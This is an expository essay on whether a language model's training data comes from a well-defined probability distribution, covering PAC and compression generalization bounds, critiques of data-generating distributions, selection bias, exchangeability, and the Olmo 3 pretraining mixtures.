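# Whether a language model's training distribution is well defined for learning-theoretic guarantees

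## What does a generalization guarantee require of a distribution?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule that fits known examples will also fit new ones. Its main results are generalization bounds, theorems that limit, with high probability, how much a model's average loss on new data can exceed its average loss on a sample. Every such theorem refers to a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible data points. The distribution is easy to write down for dice or a shuffled deck, but harder for a large language model. Developers train the model on web pages, books and computer code in proportions they choose, then on examples that people have written or selected, and then on text that the model itself has produced. The usefulness of a generalization bound for such a model depends on whether anyone can specify a distribution for these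 data, and on whether that distribution is related to the model's later use.

### Language models and their training

Tokens are short pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of ten. The model's loss on a document is the average next-token loss over all its tokens.

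Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the next-token loss on a corpus, a stored collection of documents mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses to prompts, called rollouts. A grader (a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer to a mathematical problem) scores them, and the training program raises the probability of responses that scored well. Unlike stored documents, rollouts change whenever the model changes.

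### Risk, samples and PAC learning

Here h is a trained model, which the theory calls a hypothesis, and x is a data point, such as a document. The risk of h, written R(h), is its average loss over the whole distribution, with each data point weighted by its probability. The empirical loss, R̂(h), is its average loss over the m data points in a sample. The learner can compute only the empirical loss, because the distribution is unknown at the time of learning, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008).

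An assumption about how the sample was generated connects the two numbers. The standard one is that the data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none influences another. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this assumption safe for handwritten digits collected from many different writers. Their counterexample is drug discovery. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists test only carefully chosen compounds, and these are not a representative sample from any distribution over compounds.

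*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) uses an urn of marbles to show what random sampling can guarantee. Suppose the urn holds a very large number of marbles of ten kinds, in unknown proportions. By Valiant's formula, about 2,900 random draws are enough to make it more than 99 percent likely that the kinds still unseen make up less than 1 percent of the urn in total. This number is the same whatever the proportions are. Picking marbles by hand would give no such guarantee, however many were picked.

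Valiant's framework is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A class of models is PAC learnable if some learning method, given a large enough sample, returns a model whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1−δ. This must hold for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, though the sample size needed may depend on both. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) gives the example of a visitor who happens to eat only bad papayas on an island where 70 percent of them are tasty.

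The sample size in this definition has to suffice for every possible distribution, so the literature calls the guarantee distribution-free. The theory puts no restriction on the shape of the distribution, but it still assumes that there is one. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) describes a "true but unknown distribution" that governs the sampling of every example.

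### The compression bound

PAC learnability is a property of a whole class of models. For one particular trained model, a common tool is the finite-hypothesis compression bound, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to pretraining. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) )

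R(h), R̂(h) and m are the risk, the empirical loss and the sample size. Δ is the width of the loss's range, which is 1 for an error rate. P is the prior, a weight that the analyst gives to each possible model, with the weights summing to at most 1. δ is the failure probability the analyst accepts, and the logarithms are natural. The whole term after the plus sign is the complexity penalty. The class of models is finite because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision.

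File size gives a way to measure the prior. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) points out that under the best code for a given prior, a model of weight P(h) takes log₂ 1/P(h) bits to describe. Conversely, a model whose compressed file has C bits can be given a weight of roughly 2 to the power −C. These weights add up to at most 1 only if no file is the beginning of another file. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that 2 log₂ C + 1 extra bits are enough to ensure this, which is 39 bits for a file of 500,000 bits. The shortest program that outputs the model would give the best description. Nobody can compute its length in general, but any actual compressed file sets an upper limit on it.

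The proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single model chosen in advance. Under this inequality, the average of many independent, bounded quantities is unlikely to be far from its expected value. The proof then allows each model h a failure probability of P(h)·δ and adds these probabilities over all models (a union bound), so the probability of failure for at least one model is at most δ.

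An illustrative case shows the sizes involved. Take 8 million documents, a model whose compressed file has 500,000 bits, an error between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. Then log 1/P(h) is 500,000 × ln 2, or about 346,574, and log 1/δ is about 3. The sum divided by 16 million is 0.0217, and the square root of that is 0.147. If the model errs on 30 percent of its predictions in the sample, its risk is at most about 45 percent, at a confidence of 95 percent. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David print a version without the factor ln 2, which gives a looser penalty of 0.177.)

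Almost all of the penalty comes from the length of the file. With a failure probability of one in a million, the penalty would still be 0.147. Quadrupling the number of documents would halve it to 0.074. A file of more than about 23 million bits, which is less than 3 megabytes, would push the penalty above 1. The bound would then be vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because no error rate exceeds 1. Ordinary language models are far larger than 3 megabytes, yet non-vacuous bounds exist for real models. Examples include those of Lotfi and colleagues and those that *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B with a different measure of complexity.

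The next-token loss needs one more step because it grows without limit as the model's probability for the true token approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore blend the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a share of one tenth, the loss stays within a range of 18.8 bits, and the penalty in the example becomes about 2.8 bits per token. Strictly, the guarantee then applies to the blended model, not the original.

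### Three conditions

The inequality supports a conclusion about a model only if three conditions hold:

- The sample came from a law that someone can name.
- The analyst fixed the prior P without looking at that sample.
- The risk of interest is the risk under that same law.

The bound holds only if the prior is chosen without looking at the training sample. Suppose an analyst waited until training had ended and then gave a weight of 1 to the model that came out. The term log 1/P(h) would be zero, and the penalty would fall from 0.147 to 0.0004. A model that had only stored all 8 million documents would then receive a near-perfect guarantee for new documents that it cannot predict at all. Any prior fixed in advance is permissible, and a poor one only loosens the bound, as Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Analysts may even tune their settings on the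 sample if they count the bits needed to specify those settings in the description length. Lotfi and colleagues searched 576 combinations of settings for their smallest model, so specifying one takes about ten bits.

The conditions don't restrict how developers train the model. The union bound covers every model in the class, so the inequality holds for all of them at once, including the one that training produces. Wilson's recipe for computing the bound therefore begins with training "using any optimizer". The remaining steps are to measure the empirical loss and the file size and insert both numbers into the bound. The bound still holds for the final model even if developers present the documents in a fixed order, repeat some and skip others.

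If somebody chose the 8 million documents deliberately, the way chemists choose compounds, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, and compressing the model cannot restore the guarantee. The guarantee therefore requires a probability law only for the m data points in the empirical loss. The other things that shaped the model need no such law, provided that they did not leak information about the sample into the prior.

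Tests on held-out data depend on the distribution in the same way. *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics* (Wasserman, 2015) describes splitting the data at random into two halves, choosing a model with one half by any method, and estimating its risk with the other. Because the model is fixed before the second half is used, the analyst needs neither a union bound over models nor compression. By the same formula, 10,000 held-out documents give a penalty of 0.012, far better than the earlier 0.147. But the test still estimates risk under the distribution that both halves came from.

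The requirement that training and test data come from the same distribution can matter a lot when a model is used on a rare kind of document. Suppose contracts make up 1 percent of the data. A model could fail on every contract and its overall error rate would rise by at most 0.01, well inside the penalty of 0.147. A law firm that wants the model only for contracts therefore learns almost nothing from the certificate, even though the certificate is correct.

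### What "the distribution" can mean

People who speak of the training distribution of a language model may have one of three laws in mind.

One candidate is the sampler, the procedure that picks training examples from stored data, including its weights and random seeds. The corpus is then a finite population of documents, and the risk is the model's average loss over those documents, weighted as the sampler weights them. In Valiant's illustration, the corpus is the urn and the sampler is the blind draw.

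The distribution could also be a data-generating distribution, a supposed probability law in the world that produced the corpus and could have produced other documents instead. Valiant meant something like this when he wrote that his distribution describes how often examples "occur in nature".

Others mean the deployment distribution, the law, if there is one, of the inputs that a released model receives from its users.

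The bound is calculated the same way in all three cases, but it proves something different in each. Lotfi and colleagues explicitly distinguish two of them. When their data points are whole documents, they treat them as draws from the process that produced the corpus. When they cut the corpus into chunks of equal length, they reinterpret the result as a statement about random draws of chunks from a fixed, finite dataset. Under this second reading, the analyst can make the i.i.d. condition hold because, as they remark, independence depends on how one samples from a set, not on what the set contains. Even a corpus full of near-copies allows independent draws. However, the bound then extends only from the sampled documents to the rest of the corpus. If the sample is already the whole corpus, with every document counting equally, the risk equals the empirical loss and the bound adds no information.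 Conclusions about documents that nobody has collected require the data-generating distribution, whose existence is open to doubt.

A distribution is well defined if one can state, at least in principle, the probability of each data point. It is relevant to deployment if low risk under it gives good reason to expect low loss on the inputs that users will send. A distribution can be well defined without being relevant. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe that the empirical loss is the risk under the uniform distribution over the sample, so anyone with a file of examples can define a distribution, and a lookup table of the file will have zero risk under it. The sampler of a pretraining run is also well defined, because its developers wrote the code, but users do not draw their prompts from the corpus. The deployment distribution is relevant to users, but nobody has specified it.

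## Did the text on the web come from a true distribution?

Any guarantee about uncollected documents depends on a data-generating distribution, and machine-learning texts usually assume without argument that one exists. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2026) quote a standard deep learning textbook in which the ideal is to match "the true data-generating distribution" and the only obstacle is that nobody has direct access to it. They think no such distribution exists when the data describe people.

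### Two defaults among three borrowers

Höltgen and Williamson use predicting credit default as one example. Suppose that exactly three people in a population share the same recorded attributes x, such as age, income and credit history, and that two of them default. On their view, two-thirds is the share of defaulters among these three people, and it does not approximate a true probability. The standard account instead treats the probability of default given x as a fixed fact about the world, and the three cases as evidence about it. A lender needs a rule that predicts well on average for the people it will lend to, and it can look for one without assuming that such a probability exists.

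The share depends on which population and which attributes one picks. Borrowers with the same attributes in another city, or in a better year for the economy, might default at a rate of one in ten, and nothing in the data shows which population is the right one. The frequency of an event among similar cases depends on what counts as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. In Höltgen and Williamson's example, a person's risk of lung cancer is the share of similar people who get the disease, and "similar" may or may not include age, country, smoking and diet. Adding attributes shrinks the group until only that person is left, and the frequency can then only be 0 or 1.

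The standard theory also assumes that the same distribution can keep producing data points indefinitely, so a person already in the sample could appear again. Real borrowers took out their loans once, in that year's economy, and the next applicants are other people. Höltgen and Williamson object that this assumption hides a limit on learning. Some methods can in theory keep refining their predictions down to single individuals, but in practice they can't do this for a person with a unique profile, because nobody with that profile was in the training data.

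Populations also change over time. Höltgen and Williamson trained models on 2014 income data from the four largest US states and tested them on later years, and performance was worse in each subsequent year. A defender of data-generating distributions can still posit a separate one for each year, but then a guarantee about the 2014 distribution doesn't cover the later years that people want to make predictions about.

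The dispute matters in practice when models disagree. Höltgen and Williamson cite work on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis where the predictions of models with nearly the same average loss commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points for the same individual. If that individual had a true probability, at least one of the models would be wrong, and more data might show which. Without a true probability, the developers need another reason to prefer one model. The Austrian public employment service gave no such reason when it defended a model for allocating job training by claiming that the model's predictions follow "the real chances on the labour market".

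Höltgen and Williamson have narrowed their argument. *Machine Learning Without True Probabilities*, their earlier poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, criticised the idea of sampling from a true distribution in machine learning generally, and especially in social settings. In the 2026 version, published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, they still hold that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. However, they now advise against data-generating distributions only for the social world and accept them for simpler settings such as gambling.

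### From borrowers to web pages

Language is a social product, but Höltgen and Williamson write mainly about data points that represent people, and they say that not all of their arguments extend to language models. They suggest that many languages may be stable enough that assuming a data-generating distribution is harmless, although they name the treatment of dialects as a pitfall. Applying their reasoning to web text therefore goes beyond what they claim.

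The probability of the next word depends on the population and period the text comes from. After the words "The current president of the United States is", the next word is usually "Barack" in text from 2014, "Donald" in text from 2018, and "Joe" in text from 2022. In a corpus that spans all these years, each name's share depends on how many pages from each year the collectors kept. There is no reason to treat one of the possible mixtures, rather than another, as the true distribution of the next word.

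The reference class problem is extreme for long passages. A passage of several hundred words usually occurs only once on the web, apart from copies, so the observed frequency of the token that came next is 1 and that of every other token is 0. A model that only reproduced these frequencies could not predict the next token after a passage it had never seen. Useful prediction requires treating some different passages as similar, and the frequencies alone don't determine which ones.

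Web pages are also not independent draws, because people reply to posts, copy news reports and rewrite encyclopedia articles. A defender could treat the whole web as a single draw from a distribution over possible webs. This allows any dependence between pages, but it leaves a sample of size one. With m = 1 and the 500,000-bit model file from the earlier example, the compression penalty would be about 416, so the bound would be vacuous.

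The argument is weaker for features of text that change slowly, such as spelling, grammar and common phrases. Much of the skill of predicting the next token probably comes from these features. The president's name changes over the years, but the word "President" is still often followed by a name. A fixed data-generating distribution may therefore be a good approximation for estimating average next-token loss over a few years, but a poor one for judging whether a model's factual statements are still true.

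### Guarantees for a finite population

Höltgen and Williamson propose keeping learning theory but stating its results for a finite population instead of a distribution. To show that this is possible, they adapt a classical theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the field.

Take a set of l + k items, each with one of two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Draw l of them at random without replacement for training, and leave the other k, where k is at least as large as l. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of items that models in the class can label in every possible combination. Call a draw misleading if, for any model in the class, the error rate on the k remaining items differs from the error rate on the l training items by more than ε. Then, provided that l is greater than 2/ε,

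share of misleading draws < 9 · (2l)^d / d! · exp(−ε² l / 4)

The left-hand side is the fraction of ways to pick l items out of l + k that would give a false impression of the rest. The items and their labels are fixed, and only the picking is random.

The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of l items from the remainder. If a model's error on the remainder is more than ε away from its training error, then in at least half of these second draws its error on the second set is more than ε/2 away from its training error. It is therefore enough to compare two sets of equal size, which adds a factor of 2 to the bound. A class of VC dimension d can label these 2l items in fewer than 1.5 · (2l)^d / d! different ways, however many models it contains. For any one of these labellings, the share of splits that put the two error rates more than ε/2 apart is below 3 · exp(−ε²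 l / 4). The 9 in the formula is the product of 2, 1.5 and 3.

Suppose d is 10 and ε is 0.05, or five percentage points. With 100,000 training items the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰, which is vacuous. With 1,000,000 items it is about 10⁻²¹⁴, which is negligible. The bound falls abruptly, dropping below 1 at roughly 185,000 items and reaching about 0.0001 at 200,000.

The right-hand side is the same as in Vapnik's theorem, where the population is in effect infinite. So dropping the assumption of a true distribution does not weaken the bound here, and Höltgen and Williamson's result concerns the more useful quantity, the error on items outside the training set.

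This theorem is of little direct use for language models. It covers right-or-wrong labels rather than next-token loss, and at ε = 0.05 it requires about 18,000 training items per unit of VC dimension. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of parameters, and a class with a VC dimension of one billion would require about 18 trillion items. The compression bound avoids this problem because it depends on the file size of one model. It too works for finite populations, since Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement.

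Both results require drawing the items so that every set of l items is equally likely. A developer can draw documents this way from a stored corpus, but nobody drew the corpus itself this way from the web, let alone from everything people have written. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, follow links and miss whatever site owners block, and developers then filter and reweight what the crawlers collect.

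### Selection without a random draw

When the selection was not random, the error it causes follows an exact formula, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives for averages of any kind. For l items collected from a population of N,

sample mean − population mean = ρ · √( (N − l) / l ) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, across the population, of the quantity whose average we want to estimate. For a language model, this quantity could be its loss on each document. The correlation ρ is then between a document's loss and whether the document was collected (1 if it was, 0 if not). If ρ is negative, the collected documents tend to have lower loss than the others, so the sample underestimates the model's average loss across the population.

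The formula follows from algebra alone, with no assumption about probability. The sample mean equals the population average of presence times loss, divided by the average presence, l/N. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of presence and loss, divided by l/N. Writing that covariance as ρ times the two standard deviations gives the formula. For example, if four documents have losses of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and a collector has only the two with loss 1, the sample mean is 1 and the population mean is 2, so the difference is −1. In the formula, ρ is −1 and the other two factors are both 1, so the product is also −1.

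Under random sampling, ρ is usually on the order of 1/√N, so it shrinks as the population grows. Other ways of collecting data don't guarantee this. Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents out of a trillion, and ρ has magnitude 0.005. The square root is 31.6, so the gap is about 0.16 standard deviations. A random sample of only 40 documents would typically come as close to the population mean.

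This gap can be much larger than the penalty in a generalization bound. For a model that errs on 30 percent of the documents in the population, the standard deviation is 0.46 and the gap is about 7 percentage points. With a billion documents and the same 500,000-bit file, the compression penalty would be only 1.3 points, so the bound would look tight while omitting an error more than five times as large.

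Collecting more documents shrinks the gap only to the extent that the corpus covers a larger fraction of the population. With ten billion documents and the same correlation, the gap would still be 0.05 standard deviations. If the population grew tenfold along with the corpus, the gap would not shrink.

The correlation of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of the 2016 US presidential election, which used a large survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and telling pollsters so. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as a random sample of 400. Meng warns of a paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because a conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be far too narrow.

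The value for web text could be larger or smaller, and is much harder to determine. Meng could calculate the correlation from the official vote count, but no comparable figure exists for a model's loss on the documents missing from its corpus. Even N is unclear, because it depends on whether private messages and deleted pages belong to the population. The correlation also depends on what one measures. A corpus might be close to a random selection for grammar but far from it for medical advice. Training also lowers the loss on the collected documents in particular, so for a trained model ρ reflects memorisation as well as selection.

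### Can the theory do without a real distribution?

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend the standard framework, because a distribution can be a useful model without being real. Insurers use mortality tables, although no law of nature assigns anyone a probability of dying next year. Höltgen and Williamson's exception for gambling can be understood the same way. A roulette ball obeys the laws of mechanics, but a casino that treats the spins as independent, with every number equally likely, will predict its takings well.

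This defence justifies calculating with a distribution that nobody believes in, but it doesn't show that the results will be accurate for web text. Casinos can support their model with records of a huge number of spins. The corresponding test for a language model is to compare its loss on held-out pages from the training period with its loss on pages written later. If the two losses stay close, the assumption is harmless for that kind of text over that period. The income models failed a similar test. Whether a model passes or fails, the generalization bound adds nothing to the test's evidence about later data.

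Another line of defence starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. These theorems seem to threaten learning theory even if true distributions exist, because they imply that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible situation. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible sequences. Any rule that predicts each morning from the earlier ones makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including rules that ignore experience.

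Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that nothing motivates the equal weighting, and that adopting it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They also point out that standard learning methods need both data and a class of candidate models, which the user chooses. That choice expresses a view about the subject matter. We can reasonably expect a method to do as well as possible relative to the chosen class. Learning theory shows that choosing the model with the lowest training error meets this standard and that choosing the one with the highest does not.

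Their argument gives a reason to prefer good learning methods without first proving that the world is favourable to learning. The user still has to argue that the chosen class of models contains a good one for the task. The guarantees also still assume that examples are drawn from some unknown distribution, so the argument doesn't help someone who doubts that web pages are draws from any distribution.

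Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who regarded probabilities as degrees of belief, addressed that doubt more directly. Suppose a person's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the observations is exactly as probable as the original order. De Finetti's theorem states that there is then a weighting μ over distributions Q such that, for every n,

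P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ Q(x₁) · … · Q(xₙ) dμ(Q)

This person's beliefs match those of someone who thinks the observations are i.i.d. draws from a distribution Q but is unsure which Q it is. For example, a person who considers every sequence of coin flips as likely as any reordering of it, such as "heads, tails, tails" and "tails, tails, heads", can calculate as if the coin had an unknown bias, without having to believe that a true bias exists.

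The theorem derives the "true but unknown" distribution from a judgement that the order of the data doesn't matter. The usual bounds still hold. They hold with the stated confidence for every Q, so they also hold for any weighted mixture of Qs, even if the analyst doesn't know the weights.

We must still argue that the observations are exchangeable. This is hard to believe for web pages in order of publication, since a reply cannot come before the post it answers and a page about the 2020 election results would not have appeared in 2010. The theorem also assumes that the sequence could continue for ever. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black marble are exchangeable, but the second marble always differs in colour from the first, which no mixture of i.i.d. draws can reproduce. Finite exchangeable sequences are mixtures of draws without replacement from urns, so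 Höltgen and Williamson's finite-population theorem applies to them directly.

A developer can make the documents in a corpus exchangeable by shuffling them before splitting off a test set, but the shuffle cannot include pages that have not been written yet. A developer who treats those future pages as exchangeable with the corpus is predicting that the web will not change in ways that affect the model's loss, and that prediction may be wrong.

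## What is the distribution of a pretraining mixture?

Random draws from a stored corpus have exact probabilities, so the distribution of pretraining data depends on what developers store and how they draw from it. Most companies keep both secret, but the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, from the web crawl onwards.

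### From crawl to training mix

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly archives part of the web. The Olmo developers took 104 of its snapshots, up to the end of 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Their filters removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and non-English pages. This left 38.8 billion documents.

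Two-thirds of these were exact copies of others, and deleting the copies left 12.8 billion. The developers then searched for near-copies with MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of documents, and kept only the most recently crawled page in each group. Finally, they removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as page footers. They ended up with 9.7 billion documents, about 4 percent of the original number.

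One classifier sorted these documents into 24 topics and another scored their quality. The developers trained the quality classifier to tell chatbot conversations and answers to questions from ordinary web pages, so a high score means that a document resembles those conversations and answers. They split each topic into 20 tiers by score, which gave 480 buckets, then repeated the best buckets and dropped the worst. In one example, the bottom 40 percent of a topic is dropped and the top 5 percent appears seven times, the most they allowed. If the eleven tiers in between appeared once each, the top tier would supply 7 of every 18 tokens from that topic, or 39 percent.

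The developers also added scientific PDFs, code, mathematical pages and encyclopedia articles. The table compares the pool (the stored text) with the mix used for training.

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Share of mix | Mix ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 6.89% | 2.99 |
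| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% | 4.46 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |
| Total | 9,310 | 5,930 | 100% | 0.64 |

The 7B model made one pass through this mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, while the developers stopped the 32B run at 5.5 trillion. The next stage, midtraining, was shorter. It used 100 billion tokens from a different pool of about 2.2 trillion, with much more mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of this text came from sources that the developers label synthetic, most of it written or rewritten by language models. The last stage prepared the models for long inputs. It used 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B model, about a third from long documents and the rest from the midtraining mix.

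For the 32B model, the developers ran midtraining twice in parallel with different random seeds and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. The merged model did better on mathematics than either one.

### The mixture as a probability law

During pretraining, Olmo's software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens. A data point x is therefore a sequence, not a document. Let D_k be the set of stored sequences from source k, and let w_k be the share of training that the developers give to that source, with the shares adding up to 1. The probability of drawing x is then

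p_w(x) = Σ w_k · p(x|D_k)

where p(x|D_k) is uniform over source k. It equals 1 divided by the number of sequences in D_k if x is one of them, and zero otherwise. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, give this formula and point out that it is a valid law because a weighted average of probability laws is itself one.

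For example, suppose there are eight web sequences with a total weight of 0.6 and two code sequences with a total weight of 0.4. Each web sequence has a probability of 0.6/8 = 0.075, each code sequence has a probability of 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the ten probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities are exact and require no assumption about how people write web pages. The same formula covers upsampling if each of the 480 buckets is treated as a separate source, with a weight of zero for any dropped bucket.

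Once the pools and weights are fixed, the pretraining distribution is well defined. But its support is finite, and every page that the filters removed has probability zero, as does everything written after the crawl.

The risk also depends on the weights, since the risk under p_w is the weighted average of the risks on each source. A model that errs on 20 percent of web predictions and 50 percent of code predictions has a risk of 32 percent under the weights above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same model would have a risk of 23 percent.

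### How developers choose the weights

The simplest rule is to weight each source by its size. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), developers of multilingual models often flatten these proportions so that languages with less data get more training. They raise each share to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is above 1, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 3.33, a value several well-known models have used, shares of 90 and 10 percent become 66 and 34 percent. The survey distinguishes such static mixing, where the weights stay fixed during training, from dynamic mixing, where a program adjusts them.

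*DoReMi* (2023) replaced fixed rules with a search for weights that protect against the worst case. A small reference model is trained first, followed by a second small model, the proxy, of the same size. The excess loss on a source is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, so it measures how much the proxy still has to learn there. Writing E_k(θ) for the average excess loss per token on source k of a proxy with parameters θ, the method looks for

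min over θ of max over w of Σ w_k · E_k(θ)

For a given proxy, the maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss. In practice, DoReMi moves weight gradually towards sources with large excess loss and averages the weights over the whole run. The full-size model then trains normally on the averaged mixture. Yuan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found that DoReMi's weights fluctuated strongly and needed a lot of data to settle.

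Olmo 3 used regression instead. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in detail. The developers train many small models, each on a different mixture, and measure their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They fit a formula that predicts this loss from the mixture weights, and search for the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss, subject to limits on how often any source may repeat. Olmo 3's small models had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each.

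The method assumes that a mixture that is good for a small model is also good for a large one. In the Olmix experiments, mixtures ranked much the same on models with 15 million parameters or more as on models with a billion, with a rank correlation above 0.89. Yuan and colleagues are less optimistic about extrapolating from small amounts of data, and show cases where the order of importance among sources reversed when the training data grew tenfold. This dispute doesn't matter for a guarantee, because the weights define an exact distribution even if they are poorly chosen.

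The influence of benchmarks on the distribution matters more. Olmo's optimised web mixture gave far more weight to science and software than the crawl did, and the developers obtained different mixtures when they tuned for question answering, mathematics or code. For midtraining, they tested candidate mixes on benchmarks over five rounds. A trial mix without mathematics, code or reasoning examples scored 27.5 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the final mix. The resulting distribution reflects what the developers wanted the model to be good at and is not an estimate of how people use language.

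### A separate law for each stage

Olmo's three stages have different pools and weights, so no single p_w describes all of training. An analyst could average the three stages' laws in proportion to their tokens, which would also give an exact law. But pretraining would dominate this average, even though later stages can change a model substantially. The 7B model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, which used less than 2 percent as many tokens as pretraining.

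The order of the stages matters too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained several models with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. The model scored 36.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when mathematics came last and 0.8 percent when it came first. A model that saw both kinds of text throughout scored 27.7 percent, though the averaged law was the same in all three cases.

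A generalization bound concerns only the finished model, so an analyst can pick the distribution of any one stage, or the average of them, draw sequences from it, and measure that model's loss on them. Losses logged during training can't replace this measurement, because they come from earlier versions of the model. In the run with mathematics first, the later collapse would not show up in those logs. The merged 32B model must also be measured separately, since its exact parameters never occurred in either midtraining run.

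Even within a stage, the distribution that examples are drawn from can differ from the one whose loss training minimises. Li and colleagues kept the 7:1 mixture of knowledge and mathematics but counted every mathematics loss twice. The GSM8K score rose from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose slightly. On average, training then minimised the loss of a 7:2 mixture, although the examples were still drawn at 7:1. Anyone certifying such a model has to specify which of the two mixtures the risk refers to.

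With dynamic mixing, each batch has an exact distribution given the current mixture weights, but those weights depend on earlier batches, so the batches aren't independent.

### Deduplication and the single pass

Deduplication makes the surviving documents depend on each other. Suppose two people independently write sentence A or sentence B, each with probability 1/2, and a program deletes exact copies. If two documents survive and the first contains A, the second must contain B. Without deduplication, the first document would give no information about the second. In Olmo's pipeline, a page can disappear because someone else posted a near-copy later. The quality tiers create more dependence, because a page's tier depends on how its score ranks against those of other pages on the same topic.

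Deduplication also changes which average the guarantee applies to. A copyright notice that appears on a million pages counts a million times in an average over pages, but only once in an average over distinct texts.

These dependencies violate the i.i.d. assumption if we treat the documents as draws from a data-generating distribution, but not if we draw sequences at random from the finished pool.

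A single pass through a shuffled list draws without replacement, and Hoeffding's inequality still holds. The sample average is more accurate than with independent draws, because its variance is (N − m)/(N − 1) times as large, where N is the length of the list and m is the number of draws. The 32B run covered 93 percent of its list, so this factor is about 0.07 if the order was random.

A test set drawn from the 430 billion tokens that the 32B run never reached could include documents the model has already seen. The mix contains up to seven copies of some documents, and if one copy is in the unused part, the model has almost certainly trained on another. A test on unseen documents requires setting documents aside before making the copies and removing their near-copies from the training set.

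### What repetition adds

Early language models mostly made one pass through their data (*Train Smarter, Not Longer*, 2026). Later experiments suggested that repeating data for up to about four passes was nearly as good as using fresh text, and Phi-4's developers reported gains from as many as twelve passes over synthetic data.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on the same text for 1 to 16 passes and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. In the second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found a trend in the same direction in a mathematical analysis of linear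 regression, a much simpler case.

These figures describe how much a model learns from repeated text, but the complexity penalty depends on the number of independent data points, which repetition doesn't increase. Four passes over the 8 million documents in the earlier example therefore give the same penalty as one pass, although using 32 million in the formula would seem to halve it.

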